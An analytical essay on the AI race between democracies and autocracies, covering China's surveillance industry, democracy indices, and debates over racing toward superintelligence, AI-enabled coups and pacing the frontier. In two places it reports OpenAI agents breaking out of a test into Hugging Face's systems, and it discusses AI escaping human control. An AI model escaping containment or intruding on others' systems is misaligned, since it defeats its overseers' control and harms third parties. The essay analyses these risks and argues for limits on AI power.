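"Conditions" is the unrest predicted from the weather, and "AI" is the stock of facial recognition that the police had already bought. Both are in standard deviations from the average. With an average stock (AI = 0), a one-point rise in Conditions raises unrest by 0.92. With a stock one standard deviation above average (AI = 1), it raises unrest by 0.92 − 0.23 = 0.69, a quarter less. Where the police had also bought many cameras, the reduction was more than half. AI systems bought by bodies such as schools and hospitals made no clear difference, which suggests that policing explains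 the result, rather than wealth or good local government. But the estimate is imprecise, and two of the four versions of the test narrowly miss the usual 5% standard for statistical significance.

The second half of the study follows the companies before and after their first security contract in a place with recent above-average unrest. Within two years they had produced about ten more software products than expected, an increase of 48.6%. The extra products included commercial software, and the companies became three times as likely to start exporting. The contracts bring in money and probably also useful data, because software trained on a police force's images can recognise shoppers too. Companies without such contracts did not seem to suffer.

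These findings weaken the hope that an autocracy must choose between control and innovation. They do not show that repression built China's AI industry, a reading Beraja and colleagues explicitly reject. The researchers counted new products, not breakthroughs, and their data end before the rise of large language models. Those models learn mostly from text and code rather than police camera footage, and DeepSeek did not need a surveillance contract to build R1. The researchers also note that government demand has driven innovation in democracies, as when American military research helped produce the internet.

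Their study suggests one reason entrepreneurs might trust the party a little more than its laws justify. A government that depends on a steady supply of surveillance technology has an interest in not ruining the companies that make it. This protects the companies only as long as the government needs them, and it does nothing for the people under surveillance.

### The planned AI law and the Qiushi essay

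China still has no comprehensive AI law, although the government first put a draft on its work plan in 2023. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the planning agency, said work on one would speed up. Caixin reports that she also promised laws on data, computing power and algorithms, and safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. A comprehensive law could make regulation more predictable for companies, which now face separate rules for separate uses. It would constrain the government only if companies or citizens could enforce it against officials, and Wang announced no way for them to do so.

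Two weeks later, the party's theory journal *Qiushi* published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* by Qing Yuan (青原, 2026), which warned that the most advanced models already show signs of slipping out of human control. It said that during an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) quotes the China analyst Matt Sheehan's view that no equally authoritative Chinese outlet had used stronger language about this risk, but adds that the *Qiushi* essay may represent the journal's opinion rather than a change in policy.

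The journal has at least been consistent. After OpenAI models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, its website (求是网) ran a commentary in July, Zhong Yan's (钟言) *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), which treated loss of control as a real danger and blamed America's market-led approach for paying too little attention to safety. On 27 November the website repeated the new warning in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

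The essay calls for laws, monitoring and emergency plans to keep AI under human control, along with room for industry to experiment, but it does not call for a slowdown. It also criticises countries that stretch the definition of national security to justify export controls, even though China had been considering its own limits on foreign access a few months earlier. Its warnings about the dangers of AI are much like those of researchers at Anthropic or OpenAI. But in a one-party state, keeping AI under human control can also mean keeping it under the party's control, and the essay proposes no independent check on the Chinese government's own use of AI.

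### More market, but no new constraints

China has moved towards its rivals only in how it directs industry, and even there unevenly. Private AI companies have more freedom than they did in 2021, but Beijing has tightened its control over chips and may yet restrict the best models. Surveillance has grown. The companies' freedom to publish their model weights matters to users worldwide, but the party allows it because it finds it useful.

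The party faces some constraints. Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, and another crackdown would frighten investors whose money the AI industry needs. These constraints give Chinese leaders reason to avoid some decisions, but they don't give anyone outside the party the power to overturn what the party decides.

If a Chinese AI company won in court against the security services, as Anthropic did in San Francisco against the Pentagon, that would be evidence of a new constraint on the state. Nothing like that has happened since Xi's meeting with entrepreneurs in 2025.

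## Does the division into democracies and autocracies still describe these states?

Of five states that matter in the AI contest, China and the United Arab Emirates are clearly autocracies and Britain is clearly a democracy. Researchers disagree about how to classify India. The United States is still a democracy, because its voters can replace the government, but Congress restrains the president much less than it did before 2025.

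### How researchers score a country

V-Dem (short for Varieties of Democracy) is a research project based in Gothenburg, Sweden. It asks experts on each country to answer hundreds of specific questions, such as how hard the government tries to censor the media. Five or more experts typically answer each question independently, as V-Dem explains. The answers feed several scales from 0 to 1. The electoral index (E) covers elections and the freedoms they depend on, including speech and association. The liberal component (L) covers civil liberties and the power of courts and the legislature to check the executive. V-Dem combines the two into its Liberal Democracy Index (LDI):

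LDI = 0.25 × E^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × (E^1.585 × L)

For the United States in 2025, E was 0.74 and L was 0.75. Since 0.74^1.585 is about 0.62, the three terms are 0.155, 0.188 and 0.233, which sum to the published score of 0.57, allowing for rounding. The last term multiplies the two parts, so good elections add less to the score where nothing checks the winner.

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses the same data to sort countries into four categories. A closed autocracy has no multiparty elections for the executive. An electoral autocracy has them, but they are not free or fair enough. An electoral democracy has free and fair elections, and a liberal democracy also has effective checks on the executive and equality before the law. In 2025, the United States lost its classification as a liberal democracy for the first time in more than 50 years.

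Freedom House, an American non-profit organisation, uses a simpler method. Its *Freedom in the World 2026* gives each country 0 to 4 points on each of 25 questions about political rights and civil liberties, for a maximum of 100.

| State | V-Dem category, 2025 | V-Dem LDI, 2025 | Freedom House, 2017 | Freedom House, 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Electoral democracy | 0.69 | 94 | 92 | −2 |
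| United States | Electoral democracy | 0.57 | 86 | 81 | −5 |
| India | Electoral autocracy | 0.26 | 77 | 62 | −15 |
| United Arab Emirates | Closed autocracy | 0.08 | 17 | 18 | +1 |
| China | Closed autocracy | 0.04 | 14 | 9 | −5 |

The table uses Freedom House for the change since 2017 because V-Dem recalculates its whole data set every year, so its older reports are not comparable with the latest one.

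Freedom House and V-Dem differ on whether the United States and China have converged. On Freedom House's scale, the United States led China by 72 points in both 2017 and 2025, because both countries lost five points. V-Dem's score for the United States fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025, while China's was already near the bottom of the scale, so the gap narrowed by more than a quarter in two years.

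V-Dem's categories can also mislead. Britain is classed as an electoral democracy, while Italy, with a lower LDI of 0.64, is still classed as a liberal one. Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* describes the United States as slipping towards a "democratic grey zone", but V-Dem places the country at the upper edge of the electoral democracies, and it might still belong among the liberal ones. In a commentary printed in the report itself, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call the cut-off points between categories arbitrary and some of the language inflated. They stand by the data, however, and agree that the American drop in 2025 was the largest in the country's history.

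### Are the experts too gloomy?

In a paper first circulated in 2023, the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng asked whether the apparent worldwide decline of democracy partly reflected a change in how experts rate countries. They looked at facts that require less judgement, such as how often ruling parties lose elections and whether leaders evade term limits, and found little sign of a global decline over the previous decade. One possible explanation is that experts who kept reading about democratic backsliding began to rate countries more harshly.

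V-Dem researchers replied that such counts miss much of what modern rulers do. A president can fill a court with loyalists by legal means, or a friendly businessman can buy a television station, without changing any of Little and Meng's figures. The researchers also tested whether their experts had grown more pessimistic and found little evidence of it.

Little and Meng's argument was about global averages, but a similar doubt applies to the scores for the United States, where many academics dislike Donald Trump. If that dislike explained the decline, the scores should have fallen fairly evenly. But Nord and colleagues report that the score for Congress's power to check the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in a year, while the score for freedom of association fell only from 0.94 to 0.91. Some events behind the decline are also matters of record. In 2025 Trump signed 225 executive orders while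 Congress passed 49 laws, nearly all of them minor, and he dismissed the independent inspectors general of at least 17 agencies.

The size of the decline in American democracy is less certain than its direction. V-Dem lowered its score for the United States by 24% for 2025, while Freedom House lowered its own by three points, from 84 to 81. V-Dem gives a likely range of 0.51 to 0.62 for the country's score on its Liberal Democracy Index (LDI).

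### Governments that voters can remove

In 1991 the political scientist Adam Przeworski defined democracy as a system in which parties lose elections. By this standard, the division between democracies and autocracies still matters more than any other. Voters replaced the governing party in Britain and the United States in 2024, while people in China and the United Arab Emirates cannot vote out their rulers.

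Elections also change AI policy. Trump revoked Joe Biden's main AI order after winning the presidency, and a later president could sell the government's Intel shares or cancel the contracts for tracking migrants. Chinese citizens who object to police cameras can't vote the party out, so they depend on it to change the policy itself.

India does better on this test than V-Dem's label suggests. Prime Minister Narendra Modi's party lost its parliamentary majority in the 2024 election and now governs with partners. Freedom House's *Countries and Territories* gives India 31 points out of 40 for political rights, one fewer than the United States, but only 31 out of 60 for civil liberties. V-Dem includes freedom of speech and association in its electoral index, so it can classify a country as an autocracy because of pressure on journalists and campaigners, even if the votes count. A free press matters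 a good deal to a fair election, and how much it matters partly determines whether India belongs with the democracies.

A weakness of Przeworski's test is that nobody can be sure a government will leave office until it loses. Trump tried to overturn his 2020 defeat and failed. The governments of Zambia and Mauritius left office after losing elections in 2021 and 2024, although V-Dem had classed both countries as electoral autocracies.

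### Is the United States a competitive authoritarian regime?

The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way introduced the term competitive authoritarianism in 2002 for regimes where elections are real but the incumbent abuses state power to gain an unfair advantage. The opposition can win, but it must overcome tax inspections, lawsuits and hostile media that the government's supporters do not face. In February 2025 they predicted in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States would become competitive authoritarian. By the end of the year, writing with Daniel Ziblatt, they concluded that it had become so.

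Their main test is whether people are penalised for lawfully opposing the government. Trump issued orders punishing law firms that had represented his opponents, and threatened broadcasters' licences over coverage he considered unfair. The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic also fits this pattern, since the company lost business far beyond the contract after publicly refusing one of its terms. Nord and colleagues cite a similar assessment by The Steady State, a group of more than 300 former national security and intelligence professionals, which sees the United States moving into competitive authoritarianism.

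Critics of the label point to constraints that still work. Four federal judges ruled against the orders on law firms, although the administration has appealed. Anthropic won one of its two cases. American elections are hard for a president to control because state governments run them. The political scientist Kurt Weyland argued in a 2024 book that populist leaders seldom destroy democracy where institutions are strong, and American institutions are older and stronger than those in most of Levitsky and Way's original cases.

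The evidence on elections is incomplete. V-Dem reassesses a country's election quality only in years when it holds elections, so the 2025 US scores are based on the 2024 vote, which V-Dem considered free and fair. Since then, the Justice Department has sued 24 states that refused to hand over election records and voter lists, and Trump has tried to change voting rules by executive order, though courts have blocked much of that effort. V-Dem has not yet published scores that cover the November 2026 midterms.

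The term "competitive authoritarianism" describes how the administration treats its opponents better than it describes how Americans vote. Levitsky and Way agree that the president's party can lose, so the dispute is narrower than the word "authoritarianism" suggests. They think the contest has become seriously unfair, while V-Dem's classification implies that it had not by the end of 2025.

### Technology companies and bad feedback

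Some writers consider the contest between states and technology companies at least as important as the one between democracies and autocracies. Ian Bremmer, who runs the consultancy Eurasia Group, argued in 2021 that the largest technology companies had become a kind of sovereign because they set the rules of a digital world that governments could not effectively control. His main example was that Facebook and Twitter suspended Trump's accounts after the attack on the Capitol.

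The Commerce Department's order on Fable 5 counts against Bremmer's original idea, since a single letter made Anthropic switch off its best models. Companies are also much less sovereign under some regimes than under others, as the contrast between Anthropic and Ant shows. That difference is an argument for keeping the division into democracies and autocracies. Bremmer's 2025 work fits the American case better because it describes the power of technology companies merging with that of the state.

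The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in a 2022 essay that machine learning harms democracies and autocracies in different ways. A government needs to know what its people think, but people in an autocracy hide their opinions, so a system trained on their posts reflects what is safe to say. The ruler then receives confident advice based on false information. Democracies can correct such mistakes through elections and a free press, but algorithms that reward attention spread anger and mistrust, which weakens those corrections.

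The finding that Chinese chatbots avoid questions about Chinese politics supports the first half of this argument, since officials who rely on them will learn less about public discontent. But Chinese leaders could use an uncensored model in private, which Farrell, Newman and Wallace had little reason to consider when they wrote the essay, before ChatGPT. American officials who fear for their jobs can also mislead a president even when no algorithm is involved. The essay's account of what can go wrong is good, but it relies on the distinction between democracies and autocracies and does not replace it.

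### Six AI systems and the practices they support

*From Democracies to Autocracies*, a June 2026 study by three researchers at Harvard and Oxford, challenges the division more directly because it looks at what governments do with AI instead of how they came to power. The researchers followed six systems through ten stages, from the original idea to each system's present state. They used audits, procurement notices, leaked images and journalism, most of which they examined in July and August 2025.

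At each stage, they looked for features that support any of six authoritarian practices: stronger coercion, weaker accountability, safeguards that exist only on paper, control of information, repression before anyone has acted, and exclusion of particular groups.

| System | Place and purpose | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | Licence-plate cameras in the United States | Police log vague reasons for searches, so audits achieve little |
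| Live facial recognition vans | Policing in Britain | Officers have wide discretion, and procedures vary |
| SlimmeCheck | Detecting welfare fraud in Amsterdam | It wrongly flagged foreigners more often |
| Lavender | Recommending Israeli military targets in Gaza | Analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds checking each target |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Policing in Xinjiang, China | It combines medical, phone and location data on Uyghurs, whom police then detain |
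| Sfera | Face payments on the Moscow metro | Police used it to find and detain protesters |

The researchers found these features in all six countries, though they had expected them to vary greatly between regimes. Several also became part of ordinary administration. Moscow introduced Sfera to speed up payments, and by 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests.

Flock differs from the others because no central authority runs it. Its cameras operate in more than 6,000 American cities, and its customers include shops and homeowners' associations, which own the data they collect. Informal sharing with police lets federal agencies get around state laws that restrict such data. A legislature can cancel one large government programme more easily than thousands of private contracts.

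Six cases cannot show how common these practices are. The researchers also chose systems built for surveillance, predictive policing or information control, and left safeguards against abuse for later work, so they could not test whether democracies use such systems more safely. Some of their evidence suggests that democracies do. Amsterdam is the only government known to have formally dismantled its system, after audits found bias, and outside evaluators tested the Dutch and British systems. But investigators have learned more about the technical design of China's platform in Xinjiang than about Flock's.

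Israel's Lavender targeting system is the hardest case for the division into democracies and autocracies. Israel holds competitive elections, and its military says that analysts check each target against international law. But elections mainly protect people who can vote in them, and people in Gaza cannot vote in Israel's, so they have no way to punish a government that misuses the system. Migrants whom American officers track with AI are in a similar position.

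### The five states compared

The table below separates instruments of rule from constraints on rulers. Freedom House also scores people's rights online out of 40 and marks countries down for surveillance and for punishing speech, so a lower score means heavier use of those instruments. The last column covers constraints, using V-Dem's liberal component.

| State | Instruments: surveillance and speech | Online rights (of 40) | Instruments: AI industry | Constraints: elections | Constraints: checks on the executive (0–1) |
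|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Live facial recognition | 24 | Public computing, voluntary model tests | Voters changed the government in 2024 | 0.90 |
| United States | Purchased data, pooled government records | 25 | Shareholdings, export orders, personal deals | Voters changed the government in 2024 | 0.75 |
| India | Internet shutdowns, national biometric identity system | 17 | Subsidised chips for chosen developers | Ruling party lost its majority in 2024 | 0.58 |
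| United Arab Emirates | Camera networks, prison for online criticism | 5 | Ruling family chairs the main AI company | None that could change the government | 0.26 |
| China | Camera networks, censored chatbots | 0 | Party organisations, golden shares, registration of models | None that could change the government | 0.14 |

Britain and the United States score almost the same on online rights, although Britain has much stronger checks on its executive. Across the whole table, however, states with weaker checks tend to score lower on online rights. The two states whose people cannot vote out the government have the lowest scores by a wide margin.

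In its checks on power, the United States now differs from Britain about as much as from India. Dividing the five states into democracies and autocracies hides that change, which has affected American AI policy more than anything that would move a country from one group to the other.

### Did AI rivalry cause the American decline?

If AI rivalry had caused most of the damage to American democracy, most of that damage should have come after China released its AI plan in 2017, and especially after the United States imposed chip controls in October 2022.

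American democracy ratings began to fall before competition over AI became a central concern in Washington. Freedom House notes that the country's score on its scale fell by 12 points between 2005 and 2025, under presidents of both parties. The country had lost seven of those points by the end of 2017. It lost only two more by 2024, while AI competition was becoming a central concern, and then three in 2025. The Economist Intelligence Unit also recorded an early decline, downgrading the country to a "flawed democracy" in its index for 2016. That index covers political participation and culture as well as elections, according to Pew Research Center.

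The rivalry explains V-Dem's figures even less well. The American LDI fell from 0.85 to 0.73 during Trump's first term, then recovered to 0.79 by 2023, the year after Biden imposed the chip controls. It fell sharply in 2025, when Trump was removing rules on AI companies and had begun to relax the chip controls. The causes Nord and colleagues describe include a passive Congress, purges of officials, and pressure on the media and universities. Domestic politics explains these much better than a race with China does.

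Taiwan and Japan are far more exposed to Chinese power than the United States is, yet Freedom House gives them 93 and 96 points out of 100. If fear of China wore down democracy, it should have done so in these two countries first.

The timing does not rule out a smaller effect from AI competition. Annual scores are too coarse to register one secret programme, and experts cannot mark a country down for classified uses of AI they don't know about. The decline of American checks on the president probably shaped how the country competes more than the competition caused the decline, because a Congress that had stopped supervising him could not easily object when he bargained personally over chips.

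### The Emirates as a partner of the democracies

American companies and officials often describe their side of the AI race as the democratic one, but it includes unelected governments. In May 2025 OpenAI announced a programme to help other countries build what it called democratic AI, and its first partner was the United Arab Emirates. In January 2026 the Emirates joined Pax Silica, a group led by the US State Department that coordinates supplies of minerals, chips and energy for AI. The department calls the members "trusted partners", which describes them more accurately than "democratic" does.

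There are practical reasons to include the Emirates, which have cheap energy and plenty of money to invest. Washington also wanted to draw them away from Chinese suppliers, and the Emirati company G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. Democracies have allied with dictatorships before without becoming dictatorships themselves. Portugal was a dictatorship when it helped found NATO in 1949.

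Dario Amodei of Anthropic has addressed the conflict more openly than most. In a 2024 essay, he called for a coalition of democracies to lead in AI. In July 2025, he wrote in a message to staff, which WIRED published, that Anthropic would seek investment from the Gulf even though this would probably enrich dictators. He added that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He still opposed building the largest data centres there, because control of computing power would give those governments more influence than a shareholding.

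That distinction is sensible, but Washington has approved both kinds of deal. Chips in Abu Dhabi may help the United States stay ahead of China, but they also strengthen a government that its people cannot remove. The Emirates' Freedom House score has risen only one point since 2017, so closer ties with American AI companies have not yet brought much political freedom.

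## Does racing against autocracies sacrifice the values it is meant to defend?

Whether racing sacrifices democratic values depends on how a democracy races. It gives up fairly little self-government by restricting chip sales and letting private companies compete. It could lose nearly all of its self-government in a secret, government-led rush to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost all mental work, even if it won. So far the United States has mostly taken the milder approach.

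The argument that racing defeats its own purpose goes like this:

1. An autocracy that led in AI would threaten free societies.
2. To stay ahead of it, a democracy needs secrecy, speed and central control.
3. Secrecy, speed and central control damage self-government.
4. The damage outlasts the race.
5. Racing therefore destroys what it should protect.

The conclusion does not quite follow, because a country may reasonably give up some self-government to avoid losing all of it. Suppose that a country would lose 100 units of freedom if an autocracy dominated it, and that racing cuts the chance of this from 20% to 10%. Racing then saves 10 units on average, so it is worth doing if it reduces freedom at home by less than that. Nobody can measure freedom this way, but the example shows that the argument holds only if racing destroys more freedom than it saves.

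### Would an autocratic lead be dangerous?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an AI investment fund, made the best-known case for racing in his June 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. In the essay *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that superintelligence could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition, with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, destroyed an army of similar size in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 people. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and might let the leader destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could fire them.

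Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a more cautious case by comparing two imagined futures. In one, the US government closes the gaps in its chip controls, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, China puts them to use faster, and its cheap models and data centres spread through poorer countries. Like Aschenbrenner, Anthropic worries about what the Communist Party could do at home as well as abroad, because AI could do the work of the people repression has always needed to carry it out.

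In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what it means to lead, since one country could have the best model while another has more robots in its factories or better cyber defences. A country whose model scores well on tests still needs minerals, factories and trained military units to build and use drones. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding objects that electricity took decades to change armed forces, mainly through communications, transport and logistics, and he expects AI to spread slowly too. He also doubts that China would put AI to use faster than the United States, since Chinese businesses have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate.

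These objections are stronger for drones than for cyberattacks, which need little besides a good model and computers to run it on. Ding also mocked Anthropic for expecting AI to transform the world within two years, but that forecast looks more plausible now than it did in May. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models increasingly help to build their successors. An army may still take years to learn how to use a better model. A Chinese lead would therefore be dangerous if it were large, lasted, and covered abilities that matter in a conflict, but leading a ranking for a few months would matter much less.

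### Does racing require secrecy and central control?

Aschenbrenner thinks racing does sacrifice these values. In *IV. The Project*, he predicts that the US government will be running a superintelligence project by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would "voluntarily" merge, perhaps under a defence contract, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. To keep out Chinese spies, they would accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. The limit on leaving resembles one reported at DeepSeek, where some employees had to hand over their passports. Aschenbrenner considers ordinary regulation too slow when the situation might change every week.

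Aschenbrenner's case for government control is partly democratic. Nobody elected the heads of AI companies, and he thinks it would be absurd to let one of them command the world's most powerful weapon. Elections, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the American government, while the special governance arrangements of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested". This is a good reason not to leave superintelligence to a chief executive, but it supports government control only if the old restraints would still work on a government that had superintelligence.

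In December 2026 private companies still build the leading American models and sell most of them to the public, so the race has needed much less secrecy and central control than Aschenbrenner expected. The three policies that Anthropic recommends are tighter chip controls, action against Chinese companies that copy American models by collecting their answers, and support for exports of American AI. None of them requires a national project or involves watching citizens.

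A government can use powers meant for foreign rivals against its own companies. Four weeks after Anthropic called for tighter export controls, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers against Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic's recommendations include no limits on what democratic governments may do with the lead they gain, although Amodei had proposed such limits in January.

### Could America win the race and lose its democracy?

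In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman criticize a crash project to build superintelligence, not technological competition in general. They accept, for the sake of argument, the two beliefs behind such a project: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about their own survival. They then argue that anyone who holds these beliefs should be afraid to race.

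The project could start a war before it succeeded. If China thought that American superintelligence would make its nuclear weapons useless, it would have reason to attack the data centres first, and they would be too large to hide. China would not have this reason to attack if it did not understand the danger, but then there would be no race to win. If it held off because it thought it could still win, the race would be too close to leave time for safety. Bauschard similarly warns that an overwhelming American lead could look to Beijing "like a closing window".

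The winner might also lose control of the AI it had built. Slow progress would give other states time to catch up or intervene, so a decisive advantage probably requires AI to improve extremely fast. That speed would also leave engineers the least time to check whether their methods of controlling the AI still worked.

Even an AI system that did exactly what its operators wanted could end American democracy. If it could defeat the Chinese armed forces, the people who controlled it, whether at a company or in the security services, could also use it to defeat any opposition inside the United States. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a coup would become far more likely and that democracy would depend on the goodwill of a few people.

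One remedy would be to build AI that refuses unlawful orders, as a soldier should. But somebody has to decide which principles override the operators' instructions, and the public would have little say in that decision if the project were secret. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any institution could restrain so much power. If none could, the best remaining outcome would be an enlightened despotism rather than the democracy Americans had raced to defend.

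Their reasoning is convincing if superintelligence gives its owner a decisive advantage. If AI instead spreads gradually through many companies and countries, as Ding expects, no small group would gain that much power, but there would also be less reason for a crash project. An obvious objection, which Aschenbrenner raises, is that the American military could already seize power if it wanted to, and it never has.

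### Coups without soldiers

A coup has always needed many people to occupy the parliament, run the ministries and keep communications working, and each of them can refuse, delay or warn others. South Korea's Constitutional Court found that the legislature was able to meet and reject martial law in December 2024 partly because soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove the need for so many people's help.

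AI systems that can fight, plan and administer could replace the soldiers and officials whose refusal to cooperate might otherwise stop a seizure of power. A head of government might have the systems built to obey him personally, a developer might secretly train them to favour someone, or a small group might keep the most capable ones for itself. This danger lies mostly ahead, because armed forces still depend on people to supply, repair and guard their machines, but AI is already taking over a good deal of the analysis and paperwork.

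The risk of sacrificing democratic values is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he warns that a dictator with perfectly obedient robotic soldiers and police would no longer have to fear coups or uprisings. Yet his own project relies on American generals to refuse illegal orders, and a president with the same robots would not need the generals to carry those orders out.

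*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), another proposal for a national effort, concedes that traditional checks and balances "weren't designed for this". It suggests controls like the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person or group could use the technology unchecked. That is an odd model, because the American nuclear system prevents unauthorised launches but lets the president order a launch alone.

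In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei takes the danger at home more seriously. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest threat, followed by democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, including his own. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He suggests that branches of government other than the executive may need to oversee such weapons directly.

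### Would the damage outlast the race?

Some measures are easy to reverse, as Biden's AI order and parts of the chip controls were. Secret surveillance can last much longer, as it did during the Cold War, because voters do not know about it. A leader whose army needs no human soldiers might never have to give up power.

Whether the race ends also matters. In Aschenbrenner's account, the race does end. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for rules against the spread of dangerous AI. Private companies could then develop civilian uses. Anthropic rejects the idea of a finish line and expects a continuing contest for advantage. If that is right, powers that officials justify by the race could last indefinitely unless a legislature gives them an expiry date.

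### Racing with limits

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that existing American law does not guarantee the ban he proposes on domestic mass surveillance. The government could probably record every conversation on every street without violating the Constitution. Until recently nobody could have listened to all the recordings, but AI could transcribe them and estimate each citizen's loyalty. Amodei would support new laws or even a constitutional amendment to prevent this, and he wants an international taboo on the worst abuses.

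Fixed limits would address much of the worry about self-government if they held. They would also reduce military strength only slightly, because spying on Americans does not help defeat a foreign army. But limits that exist only in a company's contracts are weak, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed.

### Slowing down

By September 2026 Amodei thought that racing within limits was no longer enough. He was reacting partly to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. His plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* has three steps. First, AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees, and Anthropic promised to do this at once. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government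 help where competition law got in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

According to Bauschard, Amodei thinks that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. Bauschard finds this position contradictory because Amodei says that AI might escape human control when he writes about safety, but treats it as a weapon that the state can control when he writes about China. The criticism is a little unfair, since Amodei also says that Chinese projects would run the risks that American companies are trying to prevent. But it does show that being ahead of China does not protect anyone from an American system that nobody controls.

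How much time the United States could spare depends on what its lead consists of. In November 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that America had ten times as much computing power as China, equal to a lead of one to two years. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the ratio at nine to one and considers it more important than America's research lead of a few months. If China had one unit of computing power and used half of it for research, and an American company matched that half unit, the United States would have 8.5 units left for running AI in its economy and defence, 17 times China's remaining 0.5. Parrack adds that slower progress would give companies time to protect their models from spies, who could otherwise wipe out the lead overnight.

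That calculation treats American computing power as a single pool, but several competing companies own it. China might combine its chips more easily. To do the same, the US government would need some of the central control that makes racing dangerous.

Slowing down also raises the question of who decides the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed a slowdown. Limits that the leading companies set for themselves might protect their position. If governments set the limits, officials would need power to inspect data centres and punish violators. They could abuse that power too, but a legislature can write the rules in public, which it could not do for a secret project.

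### Could the United States and China agree to hold back?

Ferguson argues for a new détente built on AI arms control, like the agreements the United States and the Soviet Union reached after the Cuban Missile Crisis. He thinks less rivalry between the superpowers would also reduce the pressure on American companies to behave ruthlessly.

Aschenbrenner calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". If a few months' lead could bring permanent dominance, each side would be strongly tempted to cheat. Katzke and Futerman reply that this misreads what the two governments want. In their example, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 points and the other gets 0. Let *p* be the chance that the other country holds back. The expected scores are:

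Hold back: 10*p*

Race: 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*

Holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. On these figures, even inspections that are far from perfect could give both countries enough confidence to keep an agreement.

The result depends heavily on the 2 points assigned to a country that races alone and wins. Katzke and Futerman set that number low because they expect war, loss of control or the end of democracy to undo the benefits of victory. If winning alone were worth 9 points, a country would need to be at least 50% confident that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. If it were worth 12, racing would be better whatever the rival did. Aschenbrenner expects a winner with a comfortable lead to keep its democracy, so he would presumably choose a high number. Better inspections would not settle this disagreement, because it is largely about what would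 happen inside the winning country.

Inspections may also be harder than Katzke and Futerman hoped. They expected a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from most civilian AI because it would need the largest data centres. But in 2026 companies use the same data centres to build commercial models and to try to automate AI research, so an inspector who found such a data centre would not know what it was for.

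### Competing on adoption

If Ding is right that new technologies take decades to change economies and armies, a country gains more from using AI well than from having the best model first. Using it well would require trained workers and reorganised companies, but very little secrecy. Anthropic treats adoption as one of four fronts in the competition, along with model intelligence, worldwide sales and political stability, but considers intelligence the most important.

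Competing to use AI in hospitals and factories would do less harm to self-government than a crash project, but competing to use it in police forces would be no less harmful than such a project. Anthropic includes the security services when it warns that China might adopt AI faster. A democracy that tried to match China's use of AI in those services would be building the surveillance it says it opposes. Widespread adoption would also offer little protection if a rival's better model could break into the adopted systems.

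### Disagreements about facts and about values

How large a lead has to be is mostly a factual question. Aschenbrenner thinks a two-year lead would let the United States pause for six months to make its systems safe, while a two-month lead would leave no margin. Amodei similarly told ChinaTalk that if the two countries were evenly matched, almost nothing would stop them both from pushing ahead. Ding is not convinced that a large American lead would be safer, and cites a theoretical model in which extra competitors sometimes reduce the danger. He also warns that tighter chip controls make cooperation on safety harder. Nobody has tested these claims on real superintelligence. Whether a country could undo its emergency measures is also a factual question, though the answer varies by measure.

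People who agreed on all the facts could still disagree about racing. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the US government estimates a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the US does not. A government that considers Chinese domination as bad as human extinction will race, because 10% is less than 20%. One that considers it less than half as bad should hold back, leaving aside the chance that China would lose control too. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who took the second view of the risk that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere. He said it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind.

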